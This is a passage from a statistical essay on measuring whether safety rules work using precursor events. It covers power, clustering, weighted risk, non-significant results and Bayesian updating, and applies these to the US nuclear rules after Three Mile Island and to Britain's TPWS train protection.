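Six years is optimistic if precursors were already becoming less frequent before the rule. The evaluator then has to distinguish a sudden drop from a steady decline, which is hard in noisy data. When the rule falls in the middle of the record, allowing for a steady trend roughly quadruples the number of events needed, which raises the requirement from six years on each side to about 25. Power also falls quickly as the series gets shorter. In one scenario from *Simulation-based power and sample size calculation for designing interrupted time series analyses*, the power to detect a large change was 92% with 48 observations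 but only 31% with 24.

### Events that come in groups

Three of the world's five core melts happened at Fukushima Daiichi after a single tsunami. Wheatley and colleagues estimate the average core damage frequency from all five at 3.3 in 10,000 reactor-years, with a 95% interval from about 1 to 10 in 10,000. If we count Fukushima as one accident, the estimate falls to 2 in 10,000 and the interval becomes wider relative to the estimate.

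Precursors come in groups too. The broken generators at Susquehanna and Sequoyah each counted at two reactors. If every fault did so, the variance of the count would be twice its average, and an evaluator would need about 92 recorded events before a rule instead of 46. For groups of different sizes $s$, the number of events needed grows by a factor of

$\dfrac{\sum s^2}{\sum s}$

In 2024 there were ten precursors, two of which came from the Susquehanna fault. If the other eight were independent, the factor is (8 + 4) / 10, or 1.2. But three of those eight occurred at the South Texas plant, which had only one earlier precursor in the program's history, as Hunter notes. If those three shared a cause, such as poor maintenance, the factor rises to 1.8. Engineers would have to examine the events to find out whether they did.

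Sometimes we can see that counts vary too much without knowing how to group the events. Analysts then often use the negative binomial distribution, whose variance is

$\mu + \dfrac{\mu^2}{k}$

A small $k$ means strong clustering, and as $k$ becomes very large the distribution approaches the Poisson. *Sample size calculations for skewed distributions* (Cundill and Alexander, 2015) works through a planned hookworm vaccine trial that measures success by the number of worm eggs in stool samples. A few people carry most of the worms, so $k$ is only 0.33. Detecting a 30% fall in the average with 90% power requires 505 people in each group, whereas the paper's formula would give only three per group if the egg counts were Poisson.

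American precursors are unlikely to be so uneven from year to year, but even mild clustering lengthens the time needed to detect an effect. If $k$ is 10 for the yearly count, the variance rises from 7.4 to about 13, and the time needed to detect a halving rises by half, to about ten years on each side. A longer record reduces the variance that comes from clustering, but a wider definition that adds events to each year does not. If bad years are bad for every kind of event, counting more kinds only measures the same bad year more precisely.

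### When a few events carry most of the risk

Adding up conditional probabilities, instead of counting every precursor equally, makes the total depend on very few events.

We can treat the total as the sum of a Poisson number of events, each with its own randomly drawn severity, as Wheatley and colleagues do. If event $i$ has weight $w_i$, the total is about as uncertain as a plain count of

$n_{\text{eff}} = \dfrac{(\sum w_i)^2}{\sum w_i^2}$

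events, which we can call the effective number. When all the weights are equal, it is just the number of events.

Suppose that the two precursors behind about 65% of the risk from 2015 to 2024 were equally severe, at 32.5% each, and that the other 72 shared the remaining 35% equally, at just under 0.5% each. Then

$n_{\text{eff}} = \dfrac{1}{2 \times 0.325^2 + 72 \times 0.00486^2} \approx 4.7$

The typical error of the total is therefore about 46%, compared with 12% for a plain count of 74. A decade of American data contains about five effective events, so detecting a halving of the weighted total would take around a century of data before the rule and another century after it. These figures are rough because the square-root method works poorly when a couple of events dominate the total, but a better method would still give far fewer than 74 effective events.

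The weights are also uncertain, and an error in scoring either large event would change the total more than several ordinary precursors could. An evaluator should report the plain count and the weighted total together. If only the count has fallen, the rule may have removed mild events, but if only the weighted total has fallen, there may by chance have been one less severe event in the record.

### Common events or dangerous ones

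Analysts who want more events can lower the threshold for counting one. This is how the choice looks for the American fleet:

| What the evaluator counts | Events a year | Years on each side to detect a halving |
|---|---|---|
| All event reports, at the 2024 rate | 165 | 0.3 |
| Precursors | 7.4 | 6 |
| Precursors with at least a 1 in 10,000 chance of core damage | 0.2 | 230 |
| Core damage, at 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year | 0.0095 | 4,800 |

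The four months on each side in the first row would be enough only if the rule halved all reports, and most reports have little to do with core damage. Suppose a fleet files 160 reports a year, only 8 of them describe real steps toward an accident, and a rule halves those 8. The total falls from 160 to 156, or 2.5%. Detecting such a small fall would take about 25,000 reports, or 155 years, on each side. If only the relevant reports were counted, detecting the effect would take about six years on each side.

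Adding another type of event helps detect a rule's effect only if the rule should reduce that type by about the same proportion as the events already counted. For example, an evaluator could combine generators found broken in tests with those that fail during a power cut, because better maintenance should reduce both, but including late paperwork would only add noise.

Counting only the most dangerous events gives a stronger link to disaster but leaves an evaluator with nearly no statistical power. Precursors are usually the best compromise. Someone who tries several severity thresholds after seeing the data will often find one at which the count fell by chance.

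### What "no significant trend" means

A test that finds no significant change may have had little chance of finding one. *SUPPORT Tools for evidence-informed health Policymaking (STP) 17*, a guide for health officials, warns against claiming that inconclusive evidence shows a policy had "no effect".

The NRC's annual precursor report comes close to this mistake. Hunter found no significant increase from 2015 to 2024 in the rate of precursors, overall or in any subgroup, and concluded that the agency's oversight and the plants' own risk management remained effective. But with 7.4 precursors a year, a standard Poisson test for a steady trend would miss a doubling of the rate over the decade about half the time, and the rate would have to nearly triple for the test to have an 80% chance of detecting the increase.

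Hunter has better evidence in the same report, since the total of 74 was the lowest for any ten-year period in the program's history. But precursors involving diesel generators had become more common, and the 16 in three years tied the program's record. The ten-year test for diesel generator precursors also showed no significant trend.

The only significant result among the nine groups was a decrease at boiling-water reactors, one of the two main American designs, with a p-value of 0.05. If nothing had changed and the nine tests were independent, there would be about a 37% chance of at least one result that extreme. The groups overlap, so 37% is approximate, but one marginal result out of nine is weak evidence that these reactors became safer.

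Instead of reporting that a change was "not significant", an evaluator can state the smallest effect that the data could reliably detect. With equal exposure and $\mu_0$ events expected before the rule, the smallest ratio detectable with 80% power is

$r = \left(1 - \dfrac{1.98}{\sqrt{\mu_0}}\right)^2$

With 40 events before the rule, $r$ is about 0.47, so anyone planning the evaluation would know that it could miss a 30% improvement.

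Once the data are in, a confidence interval is more informative. Suppose the 40 events fall to 30. The drop is not statistically significant, but the best estimate is a 25% fall, and the 95% interval runs from a fall of a little over half to a rise of 20%. A regulator can see from the interval that the rule may have worked very well or not at all.

Showing that a rule made no important difference requires a different test. Halsey (2025), in *Saying ‘no’ with confidence*, recommends equivalence tests, among other methods. The evaluator first decides which changes are too small to matter, for example any ratio between 0.8 and 1.25, and then checks whether the 90% confidence interval lies within that range. Even if the two periods had equal counts, each would need at least 109 events for the interval to fit.

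### Combining small studies

According to The Almanac's *vehicles turning right pose a danger to cyclists and pedestrians* (2022), an article on a local news site, right turns at red lights became legal throughout the United States partly because of a mistake about statistical significance. Many studies found no significant difference in collisions after the change, but each covered too few collisions to detect one.

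In an invented example, crashes rise from 12 to 18 in each of ten towns. No town's increase is statistically significant, and a study with 12 crashes beforehand has only about a 20% chance of detecting a true 50% increase. A reader who counts conclusions finds "no difference" in all ten studies. Together, though, the towns had 120 crashes before and 180 after, a difference that chance would produce less than one time in a thousand.

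Hauer (1983) called the routine use of significance tests in transport safety a "self-inflicted learning disability", because knowledge in that field accumulates from small, noisy experiments. He recommended the likelihood function, which measures how well each possible effect predicts the data. In the earlier example, where events fell from 40 to 30, the data are about twice as likely if the rule cut the rate by 25% as if it had no effect. If it cut the rate by 50%, they are half as likely as if it had no effect. Likelihood ratios from independent studies multiply, so five studies with this result would favour a 25% cut over no effect by about 36 to 1.

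### Bayesian updating

Bayesian analysis combines these ratios with the evaluator's beliefs before seeing the data, known as the prior. Suppose that an evaluator considers three possibilities.

| Effect of the rule | Neutral prior | After 40 events fall to 30 | Sceptical prior | After the same data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33% | 28% | 80% | 76% |
| 25% fall | 33% | 57% | 10% | 19% |
| 50% fall | 33% | 15% | 10% | 5% |

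Both evaluators learn something from data that would not have been statistically significant. But they still disagree, and the main objection to the method is that its conclusions depend largely on the prior when events are few.

Even priors meant to assume nothing can lead to conflicting conclusions when no event has occurred, as *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* points out. The 95% upper bound on the rate is 3/T under one common choice and 1.9/T under another. The paper recommends using all the available information in the prior and being candid about it. That seems right for a safety rule, as long as the evaluator also shows what a sceptic would conclude from the same data.

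Such estimates are hard to test against disaster rates because few disasters have occurred, but the record of core melts allows one crude check on a prior. International guidelines recommend a core damage frequency of at most 1 in 100,000 per reactor-year for new plants and 1 in 10,000 for old ones. At 1 in 100,000, Wheatley and colleagues calculate an 86% chance of no core melts in 15,000 reactor-years. There were three, even counting Fukushima as a single accident. The chance of three or more would be about 1 in 2,000 at that rate, compared with 19% at 1 in 10,000. An analyst who had been almost certain that the rate for all the world's reactors was 1 in 100,000 would have been badly wrong. The record is weaker evidence against estimates for new plants, since most of the world's experience comes from older ones.

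### Extrapolating from near misses to crashes

Road safety researchers have another way to use near misses, based on extreme value theory, the statistics of unusually large or small observations. They measure how close each encounter between vehicles came to a crash. One measure is time to collision, the number of seconds until two vehicles would hit each other if neither changed speed or direction. They fit a curve to the closest encounters and extend it to zero, the value at which a crash occurs.

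*Advances and Applications of Computer Vision Techniques in Vehicle Trajectory Generation* (2023) describes two versions of extreme value analysis. In the block maxima approach, researchers divide the record into equal blocks, such as hours, and keep the most extreme encounter in each. In the peaks over threshold approach, they keep every encounter beyond a chosen limit. The limit has to be strict enough to keep ordinary driving from shaping the curve, but loose enough to leave enough encounters to fit it.

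For the threshold approach, the chance that an encounter goes at least a distance $y$ beyond the limit is

$\left(1 + \xi \, \dfrac{y}{\sigma}\right)^{-1/\xi}$

where $\sigma$ sets the scale and $\xi$ the shape of the tail. When $\xi$ is zero, the formula becomes $e^{-y/\sigma}$.

Unlike Heinrich's triangle, the method does not assume a fixed ratio of near misses to crashes, and it needs no crash records. *Road safety of passing maneuvers* (2018) lists both as advantages. *Improving Crash Frequency Prediction from Simulated Traffic Conflicts* (2026) cites studies by Ali and colleagues (2023) and Wang and colleagues (2018) in which the method predicted crash frequency more accurately than regression models. Researchers can make such comparisons because road crashes are fairly common, but an industry with one disaster in 50 years cannot check its extrapolation this way.

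The main objection concerns the part of the curve with no data. *Road safety of passing maneuvers* explicitly assumes that the process is smooth enough to extrapolate to levels nobody has observed. Suppose a camera records 100 encounters a week with less than 1.5 seconds to collision, and $\sigma$ is 0.15 seconds. A crash lies 1.5 seconds beyond the limit, so $y/\sigma$ is 10.

| Shape $\xi$ | Chance that an encounter ends in a crash | Crashes a year |
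|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 0 | None, ever |
| 0 | 1 in 22,000 | 1 every 4 years |
| 0.1 | 1 in 1,024 | 5 |

With 100 encounters, an error of 0.1 in $\xi$ is normal. In practice, researchers estimate $\sigma$ and $\xi$ together, and errors in one partly offset errors in the other, but a week of video would still leave the crash rate very uncertain.

A safety rule can also disrupt the smoothness that the method depends on. If cars have an automatic brake that acts only in the last half-second before a collision, drivers may have just as many encounters at one second as before, and a curve fitted to those encounters would predict just as many crashes. To detect the brake's effect, the evaluator would need data from the last half-second, when encounters are rarest.

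The method also requires a single scale for measuring how close each event came to disaster. For a near miss between two aircraft, the scale can be the distance between them. A reactor has no natural equivalent, because a stuck valve and a pair of broken generators bring it closer to core damage in different ways.

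## Judging the nuclear rules adopted after Three Mile Island

In 1979, American reactors came under a large set of new safety rules after Three Mile Island, and the NRC began scoring precursor events. It has scored them ever since, so these rules ought to be among the easiest to judge by this method.

### What the accident led to

The NRC collected its new requirements in the TMI Action Plan. *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings* (2015), a statistical study of nuclear accidents, lists three results of the accident: full simulators of each plant's control room, risk models of individual plants and new emergency instructions. Minogue (1983), in *Interim Research Information Letter 136*, lists better training and better instruments for measuring the reactor's coolant.

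Some changes applied only to pressurized-water reactors, the design used at Three Mile Island. In these reactors, water from the core gives up its heat in steam generators. Plants reduced the dependence on mains electricity of the auxiliary pumps that take over if the steam generators lose their normal water supply. They also adopted or formalized a procedure called "feed and bleed" for when the auxiliary pumps fail too. In this procedure, operators pump cold water straight into the reactor and let hot water escape through a relief valve.

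Most of these changes help after something has gone wrong. In the earlier sum, they lower the conditional probability of disaster but do little to reduce the frequency of precursor events. If the rules worked as intended, the number of precursors could have stayed the same while their average severity fell.

### The evidence that the rules worked

The first comparison after the accident showed this pattern. In Oak Ridge's second precursor study, which covered 1980 and 1981, Cottrell, Minarick and colleagues (1984) recalculated the figure for the 1970s with their new methods because the original figure was not directly comparable.

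| | 1969–1979 | 1980–1981 |
|---|---|---|
| Reactor-years | 432 | 136 |
| Precursors per 100 reactor-years | 39 | 43 |
| Precursors with at least a 1 in 1,000 chance of core damage, per 100 reactor-years | 12 | 6 |
| Estimated core damage frequency | 2.3 in 1,000 | 1.6 in 10,000 |

The estimated frequency fell fourteenfold. The third row, which uses Minogue's counts of 52 and 8 events from before the recalculation, shows a smaller improvement. If nothing had changed, chance would produce a difference at least that large about 7% of the time.

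Wheatley and colleagues looked at a longer period and found that the frequency fell about a hundredfold after the accident, which they credit to retrofits and to learning under the Action Plan. But they put the average American frequency since 1980 at around 1 in 10,000, only about 23 times lower than the NRC's estimate for the 1970s. Both figures can be right if the frequency kept falling for many years after 1980, but a slow decline is harder to credit to one set of rules than a sudden drop would be.

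### Three events behind the early figure

Minarick and Kukielka originally gave a range of 1.7 to 4.5 in 1,000 for 1969 to 1979, and Cottrell's preface to their study attributes about half of the estimate to Three Mile Island. Minogue's letter gives the scores behind the top of the range:

| Event | Score | Contribution per 1,000 reactor-years | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island, 1979 | 1 | 2.3 | 51% |
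| Fire at Browns Ferry, 1975 | 0.39 | 0.9 | 20% |
| Loss of instruments at Rancho Seco, 1978 | 0.25 | 0.6 | 13% |
| Everything else | | 0.7 | 16% |
| **Total** | | **4.5** | **100%** |

The fire at Browns Ferry in Alabama burned through the room where the plant's control cables came together. At Rancho Seco in California, an incident involving a light bulb cut off much of the plant's instrumentation. These two events and the accident itself make up 84% of the total, so eleven years of American operation contain only about three effective events.

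The revised estimate of 2.3 in 1,000 happens to equal one accident divided by 432 reactor-years, which is the estimate someone would get by ignoring all the precursors and counting only the meltdown.

The scores for the other two events are also disputed. INPO, the industry's institute, gave the Browns Ferry fire 0.0036 and the Rancho Seco incident 0.00036, about 1/100 and 1/700 of Oak Ridge's scores, because it gave more credit for repairs and for other ways of cooling the core. Without the three large events, INPO's estimate for the 1970s was 1.2 in 10,000, slightly below Oak Ridge's estimate for the two years after the accident. This comparison shows how much the fall in the estimates depends on the scores of a few events from before the rules, but it shouldn't be used to measure progress because the figures come from two different teams.

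If we leave the same three events out of Oak Ridge's own figures, the early estimate drops to about 7 in 10,000, roughly four times the 1980–1981 estimate. This comparison probably understates the improvement, or at least the earlier danger, because rare severe events account for most of the risk. But their absence from 1980 and 1981 is only weak evidence that they had become less common. At the old rate, we would expect an average of 0.94 such events in 136 reactor-years, and a 39% chance ($e^{-0.94}$) of seeing none. Cottrell and colleagues made the same point, and doubted that plants had ruled out another event of this size.

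### A "before" period that ends with the accident

Another problem, which better scoring would not solve, is that the early period ends in the year of the accident that prompted the rules. Regulators often act because of an accident, so the record before a new rule is likely to contain one even if the underlying rate was low.

If the true rate had always been one accident in 1,000 reactor-years and the new rules did nothing, a record of 432 reactor-years ending in an accident would still suggest a rate of at least 2.3 in 1,000. The next 136 reactor-years would pass without an accident 87% of the time, so the rate would usually appear to have fallen to zero even though the rules had no effect.

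One remedy is to exclude the accident that triggered the rule from the earlier period. The top of the published range then falls from 4.5 to 2.2 in 1,000, and the drop to 1980–1981 still looks large. However, about two-thirds of the remaining 2.2 comes from Browns Ferry and Rancho Seco, so the conclusion depends on the two scores that INPO disputed.

### What had changed by 1981

Many of the required changes were not yet in place. Robert Bernero, director of the NRC's risk analysis division, wrote in his foreword to Cottrell and colleagues that plants were making the changes gradually, and he called the period transitional. Minogue noted that their extent and timing varied from plant to plant. A fourteenfold improvement would be surprisingly fast when plants were still carrying out the rules.

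Some of the fall came from the calculation. The scores were lower partly because analysts now gave some credit for feed and bleed, and we can estimate how much this matters from the study's own inputs:

- A pressurized-water reactor loses its main feedwater about 0.3 times a year.
- The auxiliary pumps then fail 2.7 times in 10,000.
- Feed and bleed fails 34% of the time.

Without feed and bleed, this path leads to core damage about 8 times in 100,000 reactor-years, compared with about 3 times with it. Giving credit for the procedure therefore cuts the estimated risk on this path by about two-thirds, even if no crew has ever had to use it. The 34% chance that feed and bleed fails came from engineering judgment, with a plausible range of 10% to 80%.

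This credit is reasonable in an estimate of current risk, since a fallback that probably works is better than none. But it is not evidence that the procedure works, because the analysts assumed that it does. To test the rule, an evaluator would need to watch crews carry out the procedure in a simulator or check the reliability of the pumps and valves it depends on.

Assumptions about repairs matter even more. The estimate for 1980–1981 varies by a factor of 26 depending on the assumed chance that crews fix failed equipment in time. If crews never repaired anything, the estimate would be 2.8 in 1,000, higher than the revised estimate for the 1970s. Errors in these assumptions largely cancel when the two periods are compared under the same assumptions, unless crews became better at repairs, which was one purpose of the new training.

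Cottrell and colleagues also have some evidence that depends less on the model. They compared the numbers of initiating events and equipment failures in 1980–1981 with what the record of the 1970s would predict. For pressurized-water reactors, eight of the nine categories were below the prediction. If each category were equally likely to fall above or below its prediction, at least eight would fall below by chance only 2% of the time. That figure slightly overstates the evidence for the rules, because small counts fall below their average more often than above it. For instance, if a type of failure happens 0.5 times per period on average, 61% of periods will have none.

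Boiling-water reactors, in which the water boils inside the reactor vessel, showed no such improvement, and the changes to auxiliary pumps and the feed-and-bleed procedure did not apply to them. If greater caution after the accident had caused the whole improvement, we would expect to see it at both kinds of reactor. But the comparison is weak because boiling-water reactors contributed only 48 reactor-years, and three of their leaks came from stuck relief valves at a single plant, Pilgrim in Massachusetts.

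### Changes in reporting and scoring

A longer record does less to settle some of these doubts than it normally would, because the NRC changed what plants had to report and its analysts changed how they scored the reports.

Plants filed about 45 event reports per reactor-year from 1969 to 1979 and 62 in 1980–1981. If plants had become more willing to report, precursors could have become less common even while the number identified stayed steady. In 2024, plants filed fewer than two reports per reactor. This drop doesn't measure how much safer reactors have become, because the reporting rules changed in between.

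The most important revision took effect in 1984, when the NRC began to require a detailed report of every reactor trip. Under the earlier rules, plants did not have to report a loss of main feedwater, one of the most common initiating events, so analysts had to add an estimate for the missing cases. After 1984 many more of these events entered the record directly, so a rise in precursors at that point could result from the new rule.

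The program also skipped 1982 and 1983 to catch up with more recent events. Its analysts finished scoring those two years only in 1997, using later methods, so the scores are hard to compare with those from the years before and after. Plants were probably still making many of the required changes in 1982 and 1983.

We can get a rough picture of the later trend by applying one threshold, a 1 in a million chance of core damage, to the yearly tables in Sattison and to Hunter's more recent count.

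| Years | Precursors a year | Of these, at least 1 in 10,000 | Changes in method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1984–1986 | 31 | 11 | New reporting rule; separate models for seven classes of plant |
| 1987–1991 | 30 | 9 | Revised classes; new screening criteria from 1988 |
| 1992–1993 | 22 | 5.5 | Credit for newly added backup equipment; owners review scores before publication |
| 1994–1997 | 9.5 | 1.5 | Much more detailed models, with fault trees for individual plants |
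| 2015–2024 | 7.4 | 0.2 | Wider screening, since the late 1990s, for long outages of single components |

Chance cannot explain a decline this large. The table is better evidence than the comparison with 1980–1981 because it does not depend on one accident. But the steepest drop came in the early 1990s, more than a decade after Three Mile Island, just as the NRC began to credit backup equipment and then replaced its models. Some of the drop must be real, since owners had recently added that equipment. The rest may come from analysts giving lower scores to the same kinds of events. Owners may also have brought scores down by pointing out safeguards that the analysts had missed, and they have little reason to point out scores that are too low.

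Sattison lists these changes and concludes that the program's reports are not an appropriate basis for overall risk trends. That seems right for the published scores, but someone could still draw a trend from the events by rescoring them consistently. Bernero promised in 1984 that the NRC would reanalyse the events of 1969 to 1981 once its methods were final.

To judge the rules, an analyst would have to score each old event twice with a modern model, once with the plant as it was on the day and once with the changes the NRC later required. The difference between the two scores would be the calculated benefit of those changes for that event. This estimate would still depend on assumed failure probabilities, such as the 34% for feed and bleed, but it would separate improvements in the plants from improvements in the models.

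### Precursors from 2015 to 2024

Hunter reports 74 precursors for these ten years, a record low, with no significant trend (p = 0.6). Two of them, both losses of outside power, accounted for most of the risk.

The diesel generator precursors are less reassuring. There were 16 in the last three years, as many as in 1990–1992, when they made up about a fifth of the 83 precursors. At the recent average, three years would bring only about 22 precursors in total, so diesel generators probably now account for most of them. This may be partly because the wider screening can catch a single generator that was broken for a long time, even if the plant had others. It is hard to tell how many such cases the analysts missed in 1990.

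Hunter's inference that the NRC's oversight remains effective has another problem besides the test's low power. The NRC oversaw every plant throughout the decade, so even perfect data would include no plants without oversight for comparison. We would expect a flat, low rate if inspectors were preventing accidents, but also if owners were careful for their own reasons and the inspectors made no difference. Although the low total is good evidence that reactors have few serious precursors, it does little to show why.

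These figures stop at the end of 2024. The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2025 Annual Report* (2026) came out in June 2026, but one more year of data at close to the recent rate would add little statistical power.

### Experience, INPO and economics

Plants might have become safer without new rules because their staff gained experience running them. If experience at each plant were the main cause, older plants should have had fewer serious precursors than new ones. Minarick and Kukielka found no such difference in the 1970s, but they had only 52 serious events, so they could have missed a moderate effect. Their result also doesn't rule out learning across the industry, in which staff at every plant learn from a mistake at one of them.

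INPO's work is a more serious rival explanation. The industry founded INPO in 1979, in response to the same accident, to evaluate plants and spread lessons from operating experience. It started work at about the same time as the new rules took effect and covered the same plants, so a before-and-after comparison cannot separate their effects. The rules and INPO probably also depended on each other. An owner might listen to INPO to avoid stricter regulation, and a rule on training is more effective if somebody teaches plant staff how to train well.

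Plants refitted their auxiliary pumps on different dates, so an evaluator could use the timing to separate the effect of the refits from that of INPO's visits. If pumps became more reliable just after each refit, whether it came early or late, the refit is the better explanation. Complete failures of the auxiliary feedwater system are too rare for this comparison, since Minarick and Kukielka had only eight. The evaluator would need a more common event, such as a single pump failing to start in a test.

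This would show whether the equipment helped, but not by itself that the rule was necessary, because some owners might have installed the equipment anyway after seeing another company lose a reactor.

Owners also had a financial reason to improve. According to Wheatley and colleagues, American plants raised their output from 60% of the theoretical maximum in the 1980s to between 80% and 90% after 2000. A reactor that trips earns nothing until it restarts, so owners try to prevent the faults that cause trips, and some of those faults are also initiating events.

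Profit gives owners less reason to maintain a diesel generator that may never be needed than to prevent initiating events. If economics were the main cause of the improvement, initiating events should have fallen more than failures of standby equipment, whereas if the rules were the main cause, standby equipment should have improved too. The recent diesel failures fit the economic explanation somewhat better, though they come from a decade long after the rules were adopted. Many American reactors changed owners from the late 1990s, which provides another way to test the economic explanation.

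Higher output also means that reactors run for more of the year and have more chances to trip, so the fall in trips per reactor-year probably understates the improvement per hour of operation.

Foreign reactors cannot show what would have happened without Three Mile Island, because foreign regulators also learned from the accident. Wheatley and colleagues estimate that plants in northern and western Europe and Canada had a much lower core damage frequency than American plants over the whole history of nuclear power, but a similar one after 1979. That would be consistent with the new American rules helping the country catch up. However, about half of the American total again comes from Three Mile Island, and the foreign scores are crude conversions from an international severity scale.

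A single plant can sometimes provide clearer evidence. The Beznau plant in Switzerland spent about half a billion dollars on protected emergency systems, and Wheatley and colleagues credit these with a large drop in its calculated risk around 1990. The date, the equipment and the path to disaster are all known in this case. But the drop comes from a risk model, so it reflects how engineers expect the systems to perform in an accident that has not happened.

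### What the record supports

American reactors very likely became safer between the 1970s and the 1990s. The number of serious precursors fell by more than chance would explain, and engineers can name equipment and procedures that should have made each remaining event less dangerous. The size of the improvement is much less certain, because the same program's results show a fourfold, fourteenfold or roughly hundredfold fall, depending on which dates, events and scores are used.

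The case for crediting the rules is strongest where a requirement blocked a known path to an accident. Before Three Mile Island, a plant that lost all mains power could also lose its auxiliary pumps. A pump that needs no mains power removes that dependency, regardless of INPO's work or the owner's finances at the time. For training and emergency instructions, the precursor record cannot show how much credit belongs to the NRC and how much to the industry.

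Even if precursors did become less common, the worst losses may not have fallen in proportion. *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings* finds that moderate events became less common after Three Mile Island, but that a few extreme accidents still dominated the losses. Precursor scores don't account for what happens after core damage, so they give the same weight to a meltdown that stays inside the containment building and one that contaminates a region.

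## Judging automatic braking at red signals on British railways

The rules adopted after Three Mile Island changed equipment, training and procedures together, so it is hard to credit the improvement to any one of them. Britain's rule on automatic train braking is a simpler case. It required one kind of device, aimed at one well-understood sequence of events leading to disaster, and train companies already had to report many of those events.

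A signal passed at danger, or SPAD, occurs when a train passes a stop signal without authority. Most SPADs are harmless. Drivers misjudge the distance slightly or overrun at low speed, according to *Signals passed at danger*, a guide from the Office of Rail and Road (ORR), the British rail safety regulator. Most signals have a stretch of clear track beyond them, usually 183 metres long, called the overlap. A train generally has to run past the overlap before it can hit anything.

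### Southall and Ladbroke Grove

On 19 September 1997 an express passed a red signal at Southall in west London and hit a freight train crossing its path, killing seven people. On 5 October 1999 a local train passed a red signal at Ladbroke Grove, closer to the city centre, and hit an express almost head-on. *Fatal Train Accidents on Britain's Main Line Railways* (Evans, 2020) gives the trains' closing speed as 209 km/h. The collision and fire killed 31 people.

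In the late 1980s, British Rail planned to install automatic train protection (ATP), which supervises a train's speed continuously. According to Evans (2013), in *The economics of railway safety*, trials showed that ATP worked but that its safety benefits would be worth only about 12% of its cost. The transport minister dropped the plan in March 1995 and asked the railways to develop something less comprehensive, which became the Train Protection and Warning System (TPWS). TPWS was also poor value. Evans put its safety benefits at £99 million and its cost at £550 million. British employers normally have to take only those safety measures that are "reasonably practicable", but Parliament passed specific regulations for TPWS, which avoided an argument over whether it qualified.

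*The Railway Safety Regulations 1999* require every train to run with a system that brakes it automatically if it passes a red signal where it could collide with another train, or approaches such a signal too fast. The requirement does not cover the risk of running into the back of a train ahead on the same track. Railways had until 1 January 2004 to comply, and the main line network installed the Train Protection and Warning System (TPWS) in 2002 and 2003.

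The minister signed the Regulations on 30 July 1999, two months before the Ladbroke Grove accident. An evaluator can therefore include that accident in the "before" period without the bias in the nuclear comparison, where the early record ended with the accident that prompted the rules. Including Southall is more doubtful, because that accident may have helped to get the Regulations passed.

A joint public inquiry into train protection, led by John Uff and Lord Cullen, saw TPWS as a stopgap for ten years at most, according to *Signalling system evolution and historical context*. TPWS is still the legal minimum, and ORR's *Train protection systems* explains that railways need to install full ATP only where reasonably practicable.

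### How TPWS stops a train

TPWS uses pairs of radio transmitters on the track. One pair sits at the signal and switches on when the signal is red. If a train crosses it then, the system applies the emergency brakes, whatever the train's speed. Another pair, some distance before the signal, works as a speed trap. Equipment on the train measures the time between the two transmitters and applies the brakes if the train is going too fast.

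Suppose that a train passes the signal at 20 metres per second, or about 45 mph, and then brakes at 1.2 metres per second squared. Its stopping distance is

$\dfrac{v^2}{2a} = \dfrac{20^2}{2 \times 1.2} \approx 167 \text{ metres}$

which is just inside the overlap. At 30 metres per second it would need 375 metres and could reach the junction. The speed trap is there for these faster trains. It may not stop them before the signal, but they pass it more slowly.

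TPWS usually intervenes after the driver has already made the mistake, and the event is still recorded as a SPAD. ORR writes that train protection systems do not prevent SPADs but do reduce their risk. The first part is slightly too strong, because the speed trap must stop some trains short of the signal.

### A level count and a falling danger

Few SPADs reach the conflict point, the place where the train could hit another one. Those that do have about a 1 in 80 chance of ending in a collision, according to RSSB, the Rail Safety and Standards Board, which is the industry's safety body. The number of collisions is then

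collisions = SPADs × share that reach the conflict point × 1/80

Suppose, with invented figures, that drivers pass 300 red signals a year, 30 of these trains reach the conflict point, and there is a collision every 2.7 years on average. If TPWS stops 24 of the 30 in time, we would expect a collision every 13 years, although drivers still pass 300 red signals a year.

So the SPAD count would fail the surrogate test from medicine, since the rule makes a SPAD less likely to lead to disaster but doesn't prevent the SPAD itself. An evaluator who used the count would conclude that spending £550 million had no safety benefit.

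The count could even have risen, because from April 2000 the same Regulations removed an exception that had let railways leave some SPADs unreported.

### Scoring each SPAD

In March 2001, the industry began scoring SPADs from 0 to 28. The score reflects how close the train came to the conflict point and how bad a collision would have been, given the trains' speed, their strength in a crash and the number of passengers. According to *Estimating the frequency of trains approaching red signals* (Zhao, Stow and Harrison, 2016), each extra point means double the risk, so one SPAD with a score of 20 counts as much as 32 with a score of 15.

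In the year to March 2014 there were 293 SPADs, of which 16 scored at least 20. As with reactor precursors, these few events contributed most to the total risk, so a couple of bad overruns can raise the risk sharply even in a year when the number of SPADs falls.

The score has another drawback for judging TPWS. If a company replaces an old train with a stronger one, an identical overrun gets a lower score, even if the brakes work no better than before. An evaluator interested in the brakes should look separately at how far trains ran past the signal and how many reached the conflict point.

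RSSB also combines SPADs with other events, such as misuse of level crossings, in its Precursor Indicator Model, which converts changes in how often these precursors occur into one index of train accident risk. RSSB's *Report on improvements in the safety of passengers and staff* (2009) found that the index had fallen significantly over ten years, and that the part due to SPADs had fallen most sharply. SPADs were the largest contributor at the start of the decade, but level crossing misuse had overtaken them by the end.

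As in Norway's offshore survey, a fixed weight for every SPAD would hide the benefit of TPWS until analysts revised the weight, and the new weight might reflect only how well they expected TPWS to work. Scoring each SPAD by what the train did avoids both problems.

### Red signals as the measure of exposure

Railways have usually divided SPADs by train miles, but a driver can pass a red signal only after approaching one, and some trains approach far more red signals per mile than others. RSSB estimates that freight trains approach 2.3 times as many per mile as passenger trains, which tend to get priority, and that empty passenger trains travelling to or from a depot approach over 4.5 times as many.

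Empty trains make up about 4% of trains but account for 18% of SPADs over the past 20 years, according to RSSB's *Train operations*. That is about five times as many SPADs per train as other trains have. If empty trains ran as far as the others, the extra red signals they meet would explain most of this difference, and their drivers would be only slightly more likely to pass a given red signal. But trips to a depot are probably shorter, so the difference in how likely drivers are to pass a given red signal is larger than this calculation suggests.

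Until about a decade ago, the industry estimated the number of red signals from small surveys of drivers. Zhao and his co-authors replaced these surveys with live data from signalling systems. One stream of messages records when a train moves from one section of track to the next, and another records when each signal changes. The researchers combined the two to work out which trains approached a red signal.

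Across seven areas, 3.3% of about 1.8 million signal approaches over three months were to a red signal. The share ranged from 1.5% to 6.9% between areas and varied even more between individual signals. At one signal in Scotland that trains had passed at danger twice, more than 80% of empty trains met a red light, but no ordinary passenger train did.

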